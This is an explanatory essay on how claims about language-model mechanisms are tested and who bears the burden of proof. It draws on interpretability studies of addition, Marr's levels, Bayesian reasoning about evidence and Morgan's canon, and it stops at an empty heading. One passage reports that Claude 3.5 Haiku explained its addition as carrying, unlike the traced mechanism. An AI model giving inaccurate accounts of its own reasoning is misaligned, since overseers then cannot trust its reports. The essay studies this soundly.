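# Claims about how an AI model works: who must prove them, and how they are tested

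## What it means to say how a model works

A mechanism claim is a statement about how a system produces its output, rather than what the output is. People often make such claims about language models, such as that a model "only copies its training data", "just predicts the next word" or "really reasons". Each of these describes the process behind a model's answers, and two people can read the same transcripts correctly and still disagree about that process.

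### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "36 + 59 =", a good model assigns most of the probability to "95" and a little to "94", "85" and other tokens. Surrounding software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce longer text such as an essay.

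The model computes the probabilities in a long calculation that uses fixed numbers called parameters (or weights), of which large models have billions. A program sets these during training. It gives the model stretches of existing text, checks the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made p larger. Training therefore lowers the average of −log p, which is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. Developers usually then train the model further, for example on conversations. The text and problems used in training are the training data. Developers keep back other material, called held-out data, to test the model on something new. MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a teaching script that trains a small model to add, tests the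 model on held-out sums.

Once training ends, a model's parameters stay the same, but its internal activity varies with the input. This activity consists of the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, to get from an input to its output probabilities. In the usual design, the transformer, some layers move information between token positions and others process it within a position. A researcher who has the parameters can read this activity, and can also make an intervention, which means changing part of the activity and observing what happens to the output. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that many leading companies keep both parameters and training data private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour.

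Engineers train the model to predict the next token, but they do not write the steps by which it arrives at "95". Training produces those steps, and no one has a listing of them. Settling a dispute about how the model adds therefore requires an investigation, whereas for an ordinary adding program someone could just read the source code.

### Three ways to add

Suppose three machines each take two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and always return the correct sum. Their answers then agree on all 10,000 possible pairs.

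The table adder holds 10,000 answers, one for each pair of inputs. To add 36 and 59, it looks up the cell for that pair, which holds 95, and does no arithmetic. The carrying adder uses the school method. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The estimating adder has two parts that work in parallel. One produces a rough total that is off by less than 5, say 92. The other adds the last digits and keeps only the last digit of the result, here 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the sum must be 95, the only one less than 5 away from the estimate.

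The machines come apart outside the range of the original test, and also when somebody breaks one part of them.

| Adder | 368 + 475 (correct: 843) | Damage to one part |
|---|---|---|
| Table | No such cell, so no answer, or a guess | Erase the cell for 36 + 59: that sum fails and the other 9,999 survive |
| Carrying | 843 | Disable the carry out of the units column: 36 + 59 gives 85, and 4,500 of the 10,000 sums come out exactly ten too low |
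| Estimating | Ends in 3, but may be 833 or 853 | Disable the last-digit part: answers land near the right ones, such as 92 for 95 |

The figure is 4,500 because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits add up to ten or more and so need a carry. The three-digit column depends on assumptions that a careful tester would state. The carrying adder must be able to repeat its step for a third digit. The estimating adder goes wrong only if its rough total gets rougher as numbers grow. An error of up to 2 per cent is harmless below 200, where it stays under 4, but at 843 it can reach nearly 17. If the error stayed under 5 at every size, the estimating adder would also return 843. And a defender of the table could always propose a bigger one, with a million cells. So this kind of test can distinguish between mechanisms specified in enough detail to yield a prediction, but it is of little use against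 a vague one.

Researchers run the same kind of damage test on language models. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a model computes an internal carry when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, overwriting that carry with the "no carry" value from another problem should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The paper also warns that such an intervention can produce the predicted answer through a spurious pathway. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that changing the activity of a group of neurons tied to the units digit changes the units digit of the answer but not the tens or hundreds. This result is hard to explain if the model looks up whole answers in a table. It fits the estimating adder, but it would also fit a carrying adder if the damage affected the written digit after the carry had been passed on.

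Of the three machines, the estimating adder is the closest to what researchers have so far described inside real models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59. One pathway arrived at a sum "near 92", another at a sum ending in 5, and the two combined to give 95. The last-digit pathway relied on a memorised addition table for single digits, so this adder contains a small table. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, which is a different method from the one the researchers traced.

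Other teams have described addition in other terms. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that some layers approximate the size of the answer while others compute its remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found numbers laid out along a helix, a shape that combines steady growth with rotation. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) varied the number of digits in the sums it gave to the small model Gemma-2-2b and concluded that the model had not learned general rules. More recently, the interpretability company Goodfire found something more general in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) reports that this model represents a number by its positions on several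 circles, one for each divisor. The number 17, for example, is at 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10 and 17 on the circle for 100. The model adds separately on each circle. Goodfire suspects that the large circle is too imprecise to tell 17 from 16 or 18 and that the small ones supply the missing precision, which would be the same logic as the estimating adder's. The same component also works out that six months after August is February, by computing 8 + 6 = 14. Goodfire calls its account incomplete because the interventions that confirmed it pushed the activity to many times its natural strength.

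### Disagreements that are only about levels

David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, argued in *Vision* (1982) that we must understand an information-processing device at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is the task. The register does addition, which is the right operation because it is defined by the conditions a bill should meet: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and a refund should cancel a purchase. The second level is the algorithm, which consists of a notation for numbers and a procedure, perhaps decimal digits with carrying. The third level is the implementation, which could be wires and transistors, or gears. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register with a completely different implementation.

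The three adders perform the same task with different algorithms. Marr also observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. The columns in the table above are based on that observation.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. Next-token prediction belongs to the task level, the representations and procedures that a model uses to predict well belong to the algorithm level, and neurons, weights and circuits (small sets of components that carry out a particular computation) belong to the implementation level. Separating the levels resolves quite a few disagreements. Someone who says "it only predicts the next token" and someone who says "it adds by combining an estimate with a last digit" can both be right about Haiku, because the first describes what training optimised and the second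 describes a way of achieving it. "It is only matrix multiplication" may also be true at the implementation level, but it doesn't rule out a procedure for adding, just as "it is only transistors" doesn't rule out carrying in a cash register. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system cannot have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) similarly argues that the phrase describes how engineers build and train the models but understates what the models do for their users.

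*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that describing a model in terms of symbols and rules can be useful at the level of the task even if its algorithm doesn't manipulate symbols. On this view, a model can obey the rules of arithmetic even if its algorithm contains no rules.

Task-level statements such as "it predicts the next token" can have testable consequences. Ku and colleagues recount earlier work in which one of them, R. Thomas McCoy, and others reasoned from the training objective alone that a model trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common string than when it is a rare one, even on problems where frequency ought to be irrelevant. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 and 17 per cent if it was 29. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and those percentages are no guide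 to the models of 2026, but this kind of inference was sound. It did not, however, identify the algorithm that produced the errors.

Some disagreements about how a model works are real. One claim is that a model adding 36 and 59 looked up 95 in a table cell marked (36, 59), and another is that it combined an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit. Both claims are about the algorithm, and they compete as explanations of a single run. Settling such a dispute takes evidence, and how much it takes depends on the form of the claim.

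### Four forms of claim

The claim that a model contains a part that does X is an existence claim, so one good example establishes it. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku goes through an internal step for Texas when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found activity associated with Texas and replaced it with the activity associated with California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for an intermediate step on that prompt. Failing to find such a part would have been much weaker evidence that none exists, because the tools miss a great deal. The team reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

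The difficulty with existence claims is the word "does". In the estimating adder, an observer who reads the two last digits, 6 and 9, can work out that the school method would carry a 1, but the machine never carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the claims that information is present, that the system uses it, and that a component has a particular role in the computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) draws similar distinctions and calls for controls aimed at the specific variable in question, since a change in the output may show only that something generally important was disturbed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a circuit computes a function is a causal claim, and that showing the information can be read is not enough to support it.

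**"It mostly does X."** One example is weak evidence for this claim, which needs a defined set of cases, a way of counting, and an estimate of how often the detection method misses. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, Haiku had candidate rhyme words active before it began the second line. They say that in the other half, the model may not have planned or their tool may have missed the planning. The result is therefore compatible with both "it usually plans" and "it plans about half the time". "Mostly" is also ambiguous when two processes contribute to one output, as in the Dallas case, where the researchers found a shortcut from the question to the answer operating alongside the two-step route. It could then refer to the share of prompts or to the share of influence on one answer, and these need different measurements.

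**"This output came from that document."** This claim concerns the history of one output. A match between the output and the document makes the document a possible source, but the claim also requires that the output would have been different, or at least much less likely, if the document had been missing from the training data. "The capital of Texas is Austin" appears in so many places that removing any one page would almost certainly change nothing, so it would be odd to credit that page. A long, arbitrary string found in only one file can more plausibly be credited to that file, but the investigator still has to rule out copies elsewhere in the data or in the prompt.

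Claims of the form "it does nothing but X" are the hardest to establish, because they deny every alternative to X, including those nobody has thought of. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the work involved in a restricted setting, testing claims about attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. Showing that a set of heads up to a given size suffices for a task required finding one such set. Showing that no smaller set suffices required ruling out every smaller set, and ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. That was possible because the number of pairs is finite, whereas nobody can list every alternative to "it only copies". In practice, a defender of that claim has to narrow it to a stated class of outputs and a stated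 set of rival mechanisms before any experiment can support it.

A "nothing but" claim is correspondingly easy to refute. If an adder correctly answers 368 + 475, and not by luck, the 10,000-cell table can't be a complete account of how it works. The Dallas experiment likewise refutes the claim that Haiku answers questions like the one it tested only by retrieving a stored completion.

The claim that a model "really reasons" can take more than one of these forms, and people who argue over it often mean different ones. The Dallas experiment supports the claim for Haiku if it means that the model sometimes reaches an answer through intermediate steps that affect the result. The experiment counts against the stronger claim that Haiku reaches its correct answers only in that way, because the shortcut was active on the same prompt.

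## Who owes evidence for a claim

People who disagree about whether a language model copies or reasons often argue about who has to prove it. One says that nobody has shown the model to reason, so it copies, while the other says that nobody has found the text it supposedly copied, so it reasons. Each treats their own view as the default, the position that stands until someone brings evidence against it, and puts the burden of proof on the other person. Philosophers disagree about whether a search for the truth should have such defaults.

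### The case for equal burdens

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that it usually should not. Their argument has three premises:

1. An uneven burden is legitimate only if it helps a practice to achieve its aim.
2. In law, formal debate and decisions about safety, the main aim is something other than truth, and an uneven burden serves that aim.
3. Where the main aim is truth, an uneven burden usually gets in the way, because it lets one view stand on less evidence than its rivals need.

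They conclude that, apart from some special cases, everyone in a search for truth has the same burden to give reasons for their claims.

The second premise conflicts with the common idea that a criminal trial is a model of careful inquiry. Unless the prosecution proves guilt, a court treats the accused as innocent to protect his rights, whether or not it believes he is. Dare and Kingsbury mention a New Zealand court that dismissed a charge of cannabis possession because the police had searched the man illegally, although they had found the drug in his pocket. In formal debate, an argument containing a factual error stands until the other team points the error out. That rule is useful for testing debaters but would be a poor way to find out what is true.

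In Dare and Kingsbury's safety example, Tim hires a handyman to clean the upstairs gutters. The handyman's ladder is too short, so Tim offers his own. Tim must then show that his ladder is safe. Dare and Kingsbury's reason is that a fall is so much worse than a dirty gutter that nobody minds a mistake on the side of caution, not that Tim made the assertion.

Dare and Kingsbury illustrate the third premise with the history of stomach ulcers. In the early 1980s, doctors accepted that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report a link with a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 submissions for its annual meeting, and Marshall's report was one of them. Marshall and Warren ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics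 as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury argue that the profession had put too heavy a burden of proof on the bacterial theory.

They also report a defence of the doctors. Acid-suppressing drugs healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within several weeks and had few side effects, whereas the first widely used antibiotic for the infection had definite side effects. Doctors therefore had some reason to demand more evidence before prescribing antibiotics, but that reason does not support the belief that acid caused ulcers.

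Dare and Kingsbury argue that new and established theories bear the same burden of proof. New theories only seem to have to do more work, they say, because supporters of the established theory did their work earlier and can now point to it. If those supporters have no such body of evidence, consensus alone does not help them.

They allow an uneven burden in special cases where it helps to bring out the truth. The buyer of a used car has to find out what is wrong with it, even though the seller knows the car far better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet and the buyer has a motive to look. For income tax, most jurisdictions instead put the burden on the better-informed party, the taxpayer, who keeps the records and so must prove the figure.

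### Having evidence and producing it

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, argue that "burden of proof" covers two requirements. An attitudinal burden is the requirement to have enough evidence for what one believes. A dialectical burden is the requirement to give supporting arguments at a given point in a discussion. They compare this to a visa, which a foreign visitor to the United States needs throughout her stay but has to show only on certain occasions, such as at the airport.

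Nobody can discharge an attitudinal burden. A person with excellent evidence for a belief still needs that evidence, just as a visitor with a visa still needs the visa, because she would have to give up the belief if the evidence turned out to be worthless. She also can't shift the burden to someone else, because it concerns whether her own belief is justified. If a colleague argues badly that a model reasons, his failure doesn't give her evidence that it copies.

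In a search for truth, attitudinal burdens are also even. Confidence in a claim and confidence in its negation have to add up to 100 per cent, so neither can be held to a stricter standard. If the evidence supports 70 per cent confidence that a model copied an answer, it supports 30 per cent confidence that the model did not. Attitudinal burdens become uneven only when someone has to act on the belief and one mistake would be worse than the other, as with the ladder.

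A speaker can meet a dialectical burden by giving an adequate argument, after which it may be someone else's turn. Even when truth is the only aim, the burden can fall more heavily on one side, because people don't have time to examine everything. A stranger who introduces himself as Chris does not have to prove it, and anyone who doubts him should say why. Someone who claims that he has achieved cold fusion, or that the Crimean War was faked, should expect to argue for it first. A person who has evidence that others could inspect should usually show it, since that is quicker than making them search.

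Aijaz and colleagues regard these as rules of thumb. They discuss an anecdote in which the pianist Edward Steuermann met a man with an essay meant to prove that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did, the man called him a liar. Normally a pianist's word about his own playing is enough, but if both men wanted to reach agreement, Steuermann would owe some evidence. The weight of a dialectical burden depends partly on how hard it is to meet, and Steuermann's would be light if there were a piano in the room, because he could simply play.

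Dare and Kingsbury are right that every belief must meet the same standard of evidence in a search for truth, but it often makes sense for one side to argue first, as their opponents say. In the ulcer case, it was reasonable in 1983 to ask Marshall and Warren for an argument against the accepted view. The 1988 trial supplied one, and it was then the acid theorists' turn to argue, but they were never entitled to believe their own theory on weaker evidence.

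Dare and Kingsbury sometimes seem to describe a dialectical burden. They define the burden as a requirement to "argue for or provide evidence" for a position, and they accept that it can pass from person to person during a conversation. Aijaz and colleagues infer, partly from the philosophers they cite, that they must mean the attitudinal burden. Dare and Kingsbury's main objection to defaults, that a default view is accepted on less evidence, does concern attitudinal burdens.

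### How far a result should move someone

A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a rule for when the evidence falls short, but most discussions don't have to end in a decision. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that the aim of a critical discussion is often only to raise or lower someone's degree of belief, and it may not matter whether that belief crosses a threshold such as "beyond reasonable doubt". If so, it is more useful to ask how much a given piece of evidence should change people's beliefs than who wins by default.

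Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, reply that everyday argument is more like a trial than this suggests. Unless people agree at the start on what each must establish, they can shift the burden of proof back and forth indefinitely. Such an agreement does help keep a discussion in order, but it doesn't establish how strong the evidence is.

Probability theory does, through the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' theorem then gives a simple rule:

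odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model gives a fluent answer with probability 0.9 if it copies and 0.8 if it generalises, meaning that it answers correctly through something it learned from other cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125 in favour of copying. Someone who began at even odds would raise their probability of copying only from 0.5 to 0.53, so a fluent answer hardly helps to decide between the two.

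Suppose the model solves a set of problems that were not in its training data. Assume this result has a probability of 0.05 if the model copies, since it would need luck, and 0.8 if it generalises. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.8, or 1 to 16 against copying. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that the model copies had odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/16 gives 9 to 16, which is a probability of 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36, so this person now thinks copying is the less likely explanation.

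| Confidence in copying beforehand | After a fluent answer | After success on new problems | After failure on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 6% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% | 36% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 86% | 99.8% |

The last column uses the same assumptions. If copying succeeds with probability 0.05, it fails with probability 0.95. Generalising fails with probability 0.2, so failure favours copying by 4.75 to 1. The result of this test could therefore have counted against either side's claim, while the fluent answer could have provided little evidence against either.

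These probabilities are invented, and in a real dispute people would mostly argue about where they come from. The 0.05 matters most. If the "new" problems closely resemble ones in the training data, a copying model might have a 0.4 probability of solving them. The likelihood ratio would then be only 2 to 1 against copying, and someone who started at 90 per cent would drop to 82 per cent instead of 36.

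The same evidence is also easy to count several times. Once it is clear that the model writes fluently, another fluent answer is close to certain under both hypotheses and adds almost nothing. Treating ten fluent answers as independent tests would wrongly favour copying by 1.125 to the tenth power, or about 3.2 to 1. The percentages in the table also assume that copying and generalising are the only possibilities and that they exclude each other. A third hypothesis, that the model copies part of an answer and works out the rest, needs its own probabilities.

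In this calculation, a default is a high starting confidence. Two people who start at 50 and 99 per cent still disagree after the test on new problems, but the test multiplies both people's odds by the same amount. Further independent tests of that strength would bring their views closer together, without their first having to agree on who bears the burden of proof. The starting confidence still needs support. Some people start out confident that a model is copying because they think copying is the simpler mechanism, an idea associated with Morgan's canon in animal psychology and with the description of language models as "stochastic parrots". That is an argument about prior probability, and it may be good or bad.

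### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Both speakers at the start of this section argued from ignorance, taking their own view to be true because nobody has proved the opposite. Logic textbooks list this as a fallacy. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, shows that the same reasoning can support opposite conclusions: silicone breast implants are safe because no one has proved that they are unsafe, and unsafe because no one has proved that they are safe. If the premises mean only that nobody has looked, neither conclusion follows, and the sensible response is to suspend judgement.

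A lack of evidence for a claim can count against it if somebody has looked. Tuzet imagines searching a room for a man called Robert, including behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe. Not finding him is good evidence that he isn't in that room, but no evidence about the room next door. Tuzet calls the result of such a search negative evidence, as opposed to a mere absence of evidence. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) accordingly treats the textbook examples of that argument as inductive arguments that are weak because of their content, not their form.

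Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, set out what the strength depends on. One factor is the test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds the thing if the thing is there. Another is its selectivity, the probability that it finds nothing if there is nothing to find. The third is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. If T is the hypothesis and e a positive result, the probability that T is false after a negative result is

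P(not T | not e) = P(not e | not T) P(not T) / [P(not e | not T) P(not T) + P(not e | T) P(T)]

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) explains that the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved otherwise is very weak because people doubt that any available test could detect ghosts, and they also think ghosts are unlikely to begin with. The argument that a drug is safe because properly designed trials found no toxic effects is much stronger, since a toxic drug would probably have produced some.

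The same formula applies to a search for copied text. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model's paragraph reproduces a passage in the training data word for word, and a search finds no match. If the search had a 95 per cent chance of finding the passage and wrongly reports a match 1 per cent of the time, the probability of copying falls to about 5 per cent. If the search covered only a tenth of the data, and so had a 10 per cent chance of finding the passage, the probability falls only to about 48 per cent. Both results could be reported as "we searched and found nothing". Even the thorough search is evidence only against word-for-word copying, since the model could have reworded a source.

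Hahn and colleagues use the term "epistemic closure" for the completeness of the record that someone consults. A railway timetable is nearly complete, so a traveller who doesn't see Hatfield listed can conclude that the train does not stop there. In their other example, the organiser of a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This means Smith is coming if everybody has replied, but it is no evidence if nobody has, and in between it is stronger evidence the more people have replied. A published sample of a model's training data is also an incomplete record, so failing to find a text in it is only partial evidence that the text is missing from the full data.

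People's judgements seem to roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues and asked how convinced a character should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments from a more reliable source scored 5.58 on average, compared with 3.21 for a less reliable one. Positive arguments scored slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 versus 4.27). The case that people should rate arguments this way comes from probability theory, not from the experiment.

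Success on new problems is also stronger evidence than failure. Starting from even odds, success raises the probability that the model generalises to 94 per cent, whereas failure raises the probability that it copies to only 83 per cent. This is because a model that generalises can still fail on a hard problem, and with these numbers that happens more often than a copying model succeeds by luck.

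### Copying, reasoning and suspending judgement

"It only copies" is a positive claim about a model's mechanism, though it can sound modest because it denies the model an ability. It means the model does nothing but copy, and "nothing but" claims are the hardest kind to establish. "It really reasons" is also a positive claim, and anyone who believes either claim has an attitudinal burden, which means they need evidence to justify their belief.

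The slogan "she who asserts must prove" gives neither side an advantage. *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović, 2020) identifies three readings under which only one party has to prove anything. One puts the burden on whoever speaks first, but who speaks first is an accident of the conversation. Another puts it on whoever challenges an accepted view. This is reasonable if the view is accepted on good evidence, but people at an AI company and their critics may each regard their own view as the accepted one. The third puts it on whoever makes the positive claim, and here both sides make one. Rewording the first claim as "it does not reason" doesn't remove the burden, because people can and do prove negative claims, as the traveller with the timetable did.

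A person can also doubt a claim without defending the opposite one. Walton and Macagno call this a dissent, in which one party has a thesis and the other only doubts it, and distinguish it from a dispute, in which each party has a thesis to prove. A critic who only doubts that a model reasons does not have to show that it copies. Suppose a company cites a high score on a mathematics test as proof of reasoning, and the critic finds the test questions and answers in the training data. This removes much of the support for the company's claim, but it does not establish that the model copied the answers, since it might have solved the problems anyway. Bodlović similarly argues that undercutting the evidence for any well-supported view returns the discussion to its starting point without winning it. If the critic goes on to claim that the model only copies, the dissent becomes a dispute, and the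 critic needs evidence too.

Suspending judgement is a third position that can also carry a burden of proof. Aijaz and colleagues treat a committed neutral stance as a positive attitude towards a further proposition, that it is not appropriate to have a view. So someone who insists that nobody can tell whether a model copied an answer needs to show that the existing evidence doesn't settle the question, for instance because every result so far is about equally probable whether or not the model copied it. A single good test on new problems could prove this person wrong. Someone who hasn't looked into the matter has made no such claim, but is in no position to tell others that they shouldn't have an opinion.

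### When someone has to act

People also use claims about mechanism to make decisions, and then the consequences of error matter. Suppose an engineering firm wants to let a model handle unfamiliar problems without a human check. The firm gains 1 unit on each problem if the model generalises and loses 19 if it only copies. Relying on the model is worthwhile only if the probability that it generalises is above 95 per cent, because at 95 per cent the expected gain (0.95 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19). The person whose confidence in copying fell to 36 per cent now thinks the model probably generalises, with a probability of 64 per cent, but should still not rely on it.

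Bodlović describes this as the difference between a cognitive presumption, which is about what is most plausible, and a practical one, which is about how to proceed under uncertainty. In his example, a couple is deciding whether to go to a party where they have about an even chance of meeting a man they detest. They may sensibly act as if he will be there without believing that he will.

Different decisions can call for opposite working assumptions about a model. The engineering firm should act as if the model copies until it has good evidence that the model generalises. A safety team worried that the model could help with an attack that no document describes should instead act as if it generalises. A publisher about to print the model's prose as original work should want evidence against copying. All three can be right to be cautious, even with the same model and the same evidence, so caution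 can't justify a general default about how the model works.

### When one side holds the evidence

The training data and weights would help settle many of these disputes, and often only the developer has them. Dare and Kingsbury's special cases suggest different answers here. The developer has the records, as the taxpayer does, but it may also have the car seller's motive to disclose selectively. The used-car rule works because a buyer can have the car inspected, and an outsider can't inspect a model whose weights and data are private. The tax case is therefore the closer comparison, as long as somebody can check what the developer reports.

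Bodlović gives a smaller example of the same principle. David tells Luke that it is Luke's turn to buy the drinks. Luke says he paid for the last round, and he has the receipt in his pocket. David started the argument, but the quickest way to end it is for Luke to show the receipt.

A developer is in Luke's position if it publicly claims that its model reasoned its way to an answer and it could check whether that answer was in the training data. It should run the search and report how complete it was. This is much less demanding than publishing the entire dataset, which could expose private or commercially valuable material, and the strength of an obligation to provide evidence depends on how hard it is to meet. The case for demanding a search is weaker if the search would be expensive or the developer has made no claim about how the model reached its answer, unless a decision depends on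 the result. For high-stakes claims, an independent examiner with access to the training data could run the search, since a developer's own report of "no match" is useful only to the extent that it is reliable.

An outsider who says a model "only copies" needs evidence for that claim throughout the argument. Walton and Macagno distinguish the global burden, which is what a party must establish overall, from the local burdens that arise along the way. The developer may owe a local contribution, such as a search result, while the critic still has to establish copying. A critic without access has a good reason for lacking evidence, but the claim still needs it.

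Tuzet notes that a failure to produce evidence can itself be evidence when one would expect the person to produce it. The strength of that evidence again depends on the likelihood ratio. Many leading companies routinely keep their data private. If a company would refuse with a probability of 0.95 when its model had copied and 0.9 when it had not, a refusal would raise the probability of copying from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. A refusal would mean more from a company that routinely allows such searches. If the probability of refusal were 0.8 after copying and 0.1 otherwise, it would raise the probability of copying from 50 to 89 per cent. A court hearing a copyright case may be able to compel disclosure, but in an ordinary argument people usually have to judge the refusal itself.

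## Whether the simpler mechanism should be presumed

Someone who starts out 90 or 99 per cent confident that a language model copies needs a reason for that confidence. The usual reason is that copying is the simpler mechanism, and that people should presume the simpler mechanism until somebody proves otherwise. Psychologists who study animals have argued about the same presumption for over a century, because animals can't describe what they are doing and psychologists have to infer the mechanism from behaviour.

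### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that an observer should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could have produced it. Morgan's dog Tony illustrates why he wanted such a rule. Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had watched him learn to do it. Tony used to push his head through the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. He needed many more attempts before he could do it reliably. A visitor who had not seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

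Morgan did not defend his canon as a form of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more things than one needs, although people often treat it as one. He accepted that "the animal reasoned" may be the simpler explanation and denied that simplicity guarantees truth. In a later edition he added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher faculty if independent evidence suggests the animal has it.

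In essays published in 1998 and 2005, the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised the canon because it guards against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, but not against denying it an ability it has. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the tendency to make the second error "anthropodenial". Sober also pointed out that parsimony can favour the higher faculty. Suppose humans and chimpanzees behave alike, and humans do so by working out what others can see. If chimpanzees do the same, the mechanism may have evolved once, in a common ancestor, whereas if they use a different mechanism, evolution had to produce two. This argument does not carry over directly to language models, which share no ancestor with us.

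Tony was about equally likely to open the gate whether he understood latches or had stumbled on a trick, so his success was poor evidence for either explanation. Morgan could tell which was right because he had seen the dog learn, and applying the canon can't replace that kind of information.

### Treating "no mind" as the null hypothesis

Some researchers state the presumption in statistical terms, with "the animal has no such ability" as their null hypothesis. A null hypothesis usually states that there is no real difference between two conditions of an experiment. The cognitive scientist Trott explains in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?* that researchers measure the difference and then ask how probable a difference at least that large would be if the null were true. This probability is the p-value. If it is below a threshold, commonly 0.05, they reject the null. Otherwise they fail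 to reject it, which is different from showing that it is true. A small experiment can easily miss an ability that the animals have, so finding nothing is only weak evidence of absence, as it is when researchers search only a tenth of the training data.

"No mind" is also unsuitable as a null hypothesis, because a null has to specify how the measurements would be distributed, such as two groups of apes looking at a box for equally long on average. "Apes have no idea what others see" doesn't specify this without an account of what the apes do instead. An ape with no idea what others see might still look longer in one condition than in the other because it follows a good rule about behaviour, so rejecting "no difference" wouldn't refute the claim.

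Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss examined this use of statistics in *Anthropomorphism, Anthropectomy, and the Null Hypothesis* (2014). They concluded that animal research is sometimes biased against human-like abilities, either because of how researchers choose the null or because they would rather miss a real ability than wrongly announce one. They argued that neither preference is part of statistical testing itself. A researcher can have good reason to prefer one error to the other because of their consequences, as with the borrowed ladder, but that doesn't make the null more probable.

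Trott adds that rejecting a null hypothesis is uninteresting if nobody believed it. An experiment could reject the hypothesis that anvils and feathers are equally likely to break a glass, and nobody would learn anything. Similarly, a high score on a mathematics test lets a researcher reject the hypothesis that a model answers at random, but people who say the model copies don't believe it answers at random. Trott recommends what the biophysicist John Platt called strong inference, which means running experiments where rival theories predict different results, so that either result counts against one of them.

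### What "simpler" means

Which of the three adding machines described earlier is simplest depends on what "simpler" means. The table adder takes the fewest steps, but it needs a million stored answers for three-digit sums. The carrying adder takes more steps, but it can add numbers of any length using 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A presumption for the fewest steps therefore favours the table, while a presumption for the least storage favours carrying. Morgan's canon uses a third criterion, the amount of intelligence involved, and would presumably favour the table, however large it has to be.

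Storage matters for real models too. *The Mimicry Trap*, by the neurobiologist Gilestro, compares the size of Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, with that of its training text. The weights take up about 140 gigabytes and the text at least 4 to 15 terabytes, so the model is roughly 30 to 100 times smaller. Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, but a complete lookup table of the training text would still not fit. This rules out only the view that the model stores everything. As Gilestro says, a model could still memorise particular passages, rare facts and test questions.

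The mechanism that is simplest to describe may also not be the one that training produces first. Gilestro cites an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which a small network learned modular arithmetic, the kind used to add hours on a clock. The network first memorised its examples and later developed a compact procedure that also worked on new ones. Presuming that it memorised would have been right early in training and wrong later. So anyone who defends a high starting confidence in copying because it is simpler has to say which kind of simplicity they mean and why training would favour it for the task.

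### Do chimpanzees know what others see?

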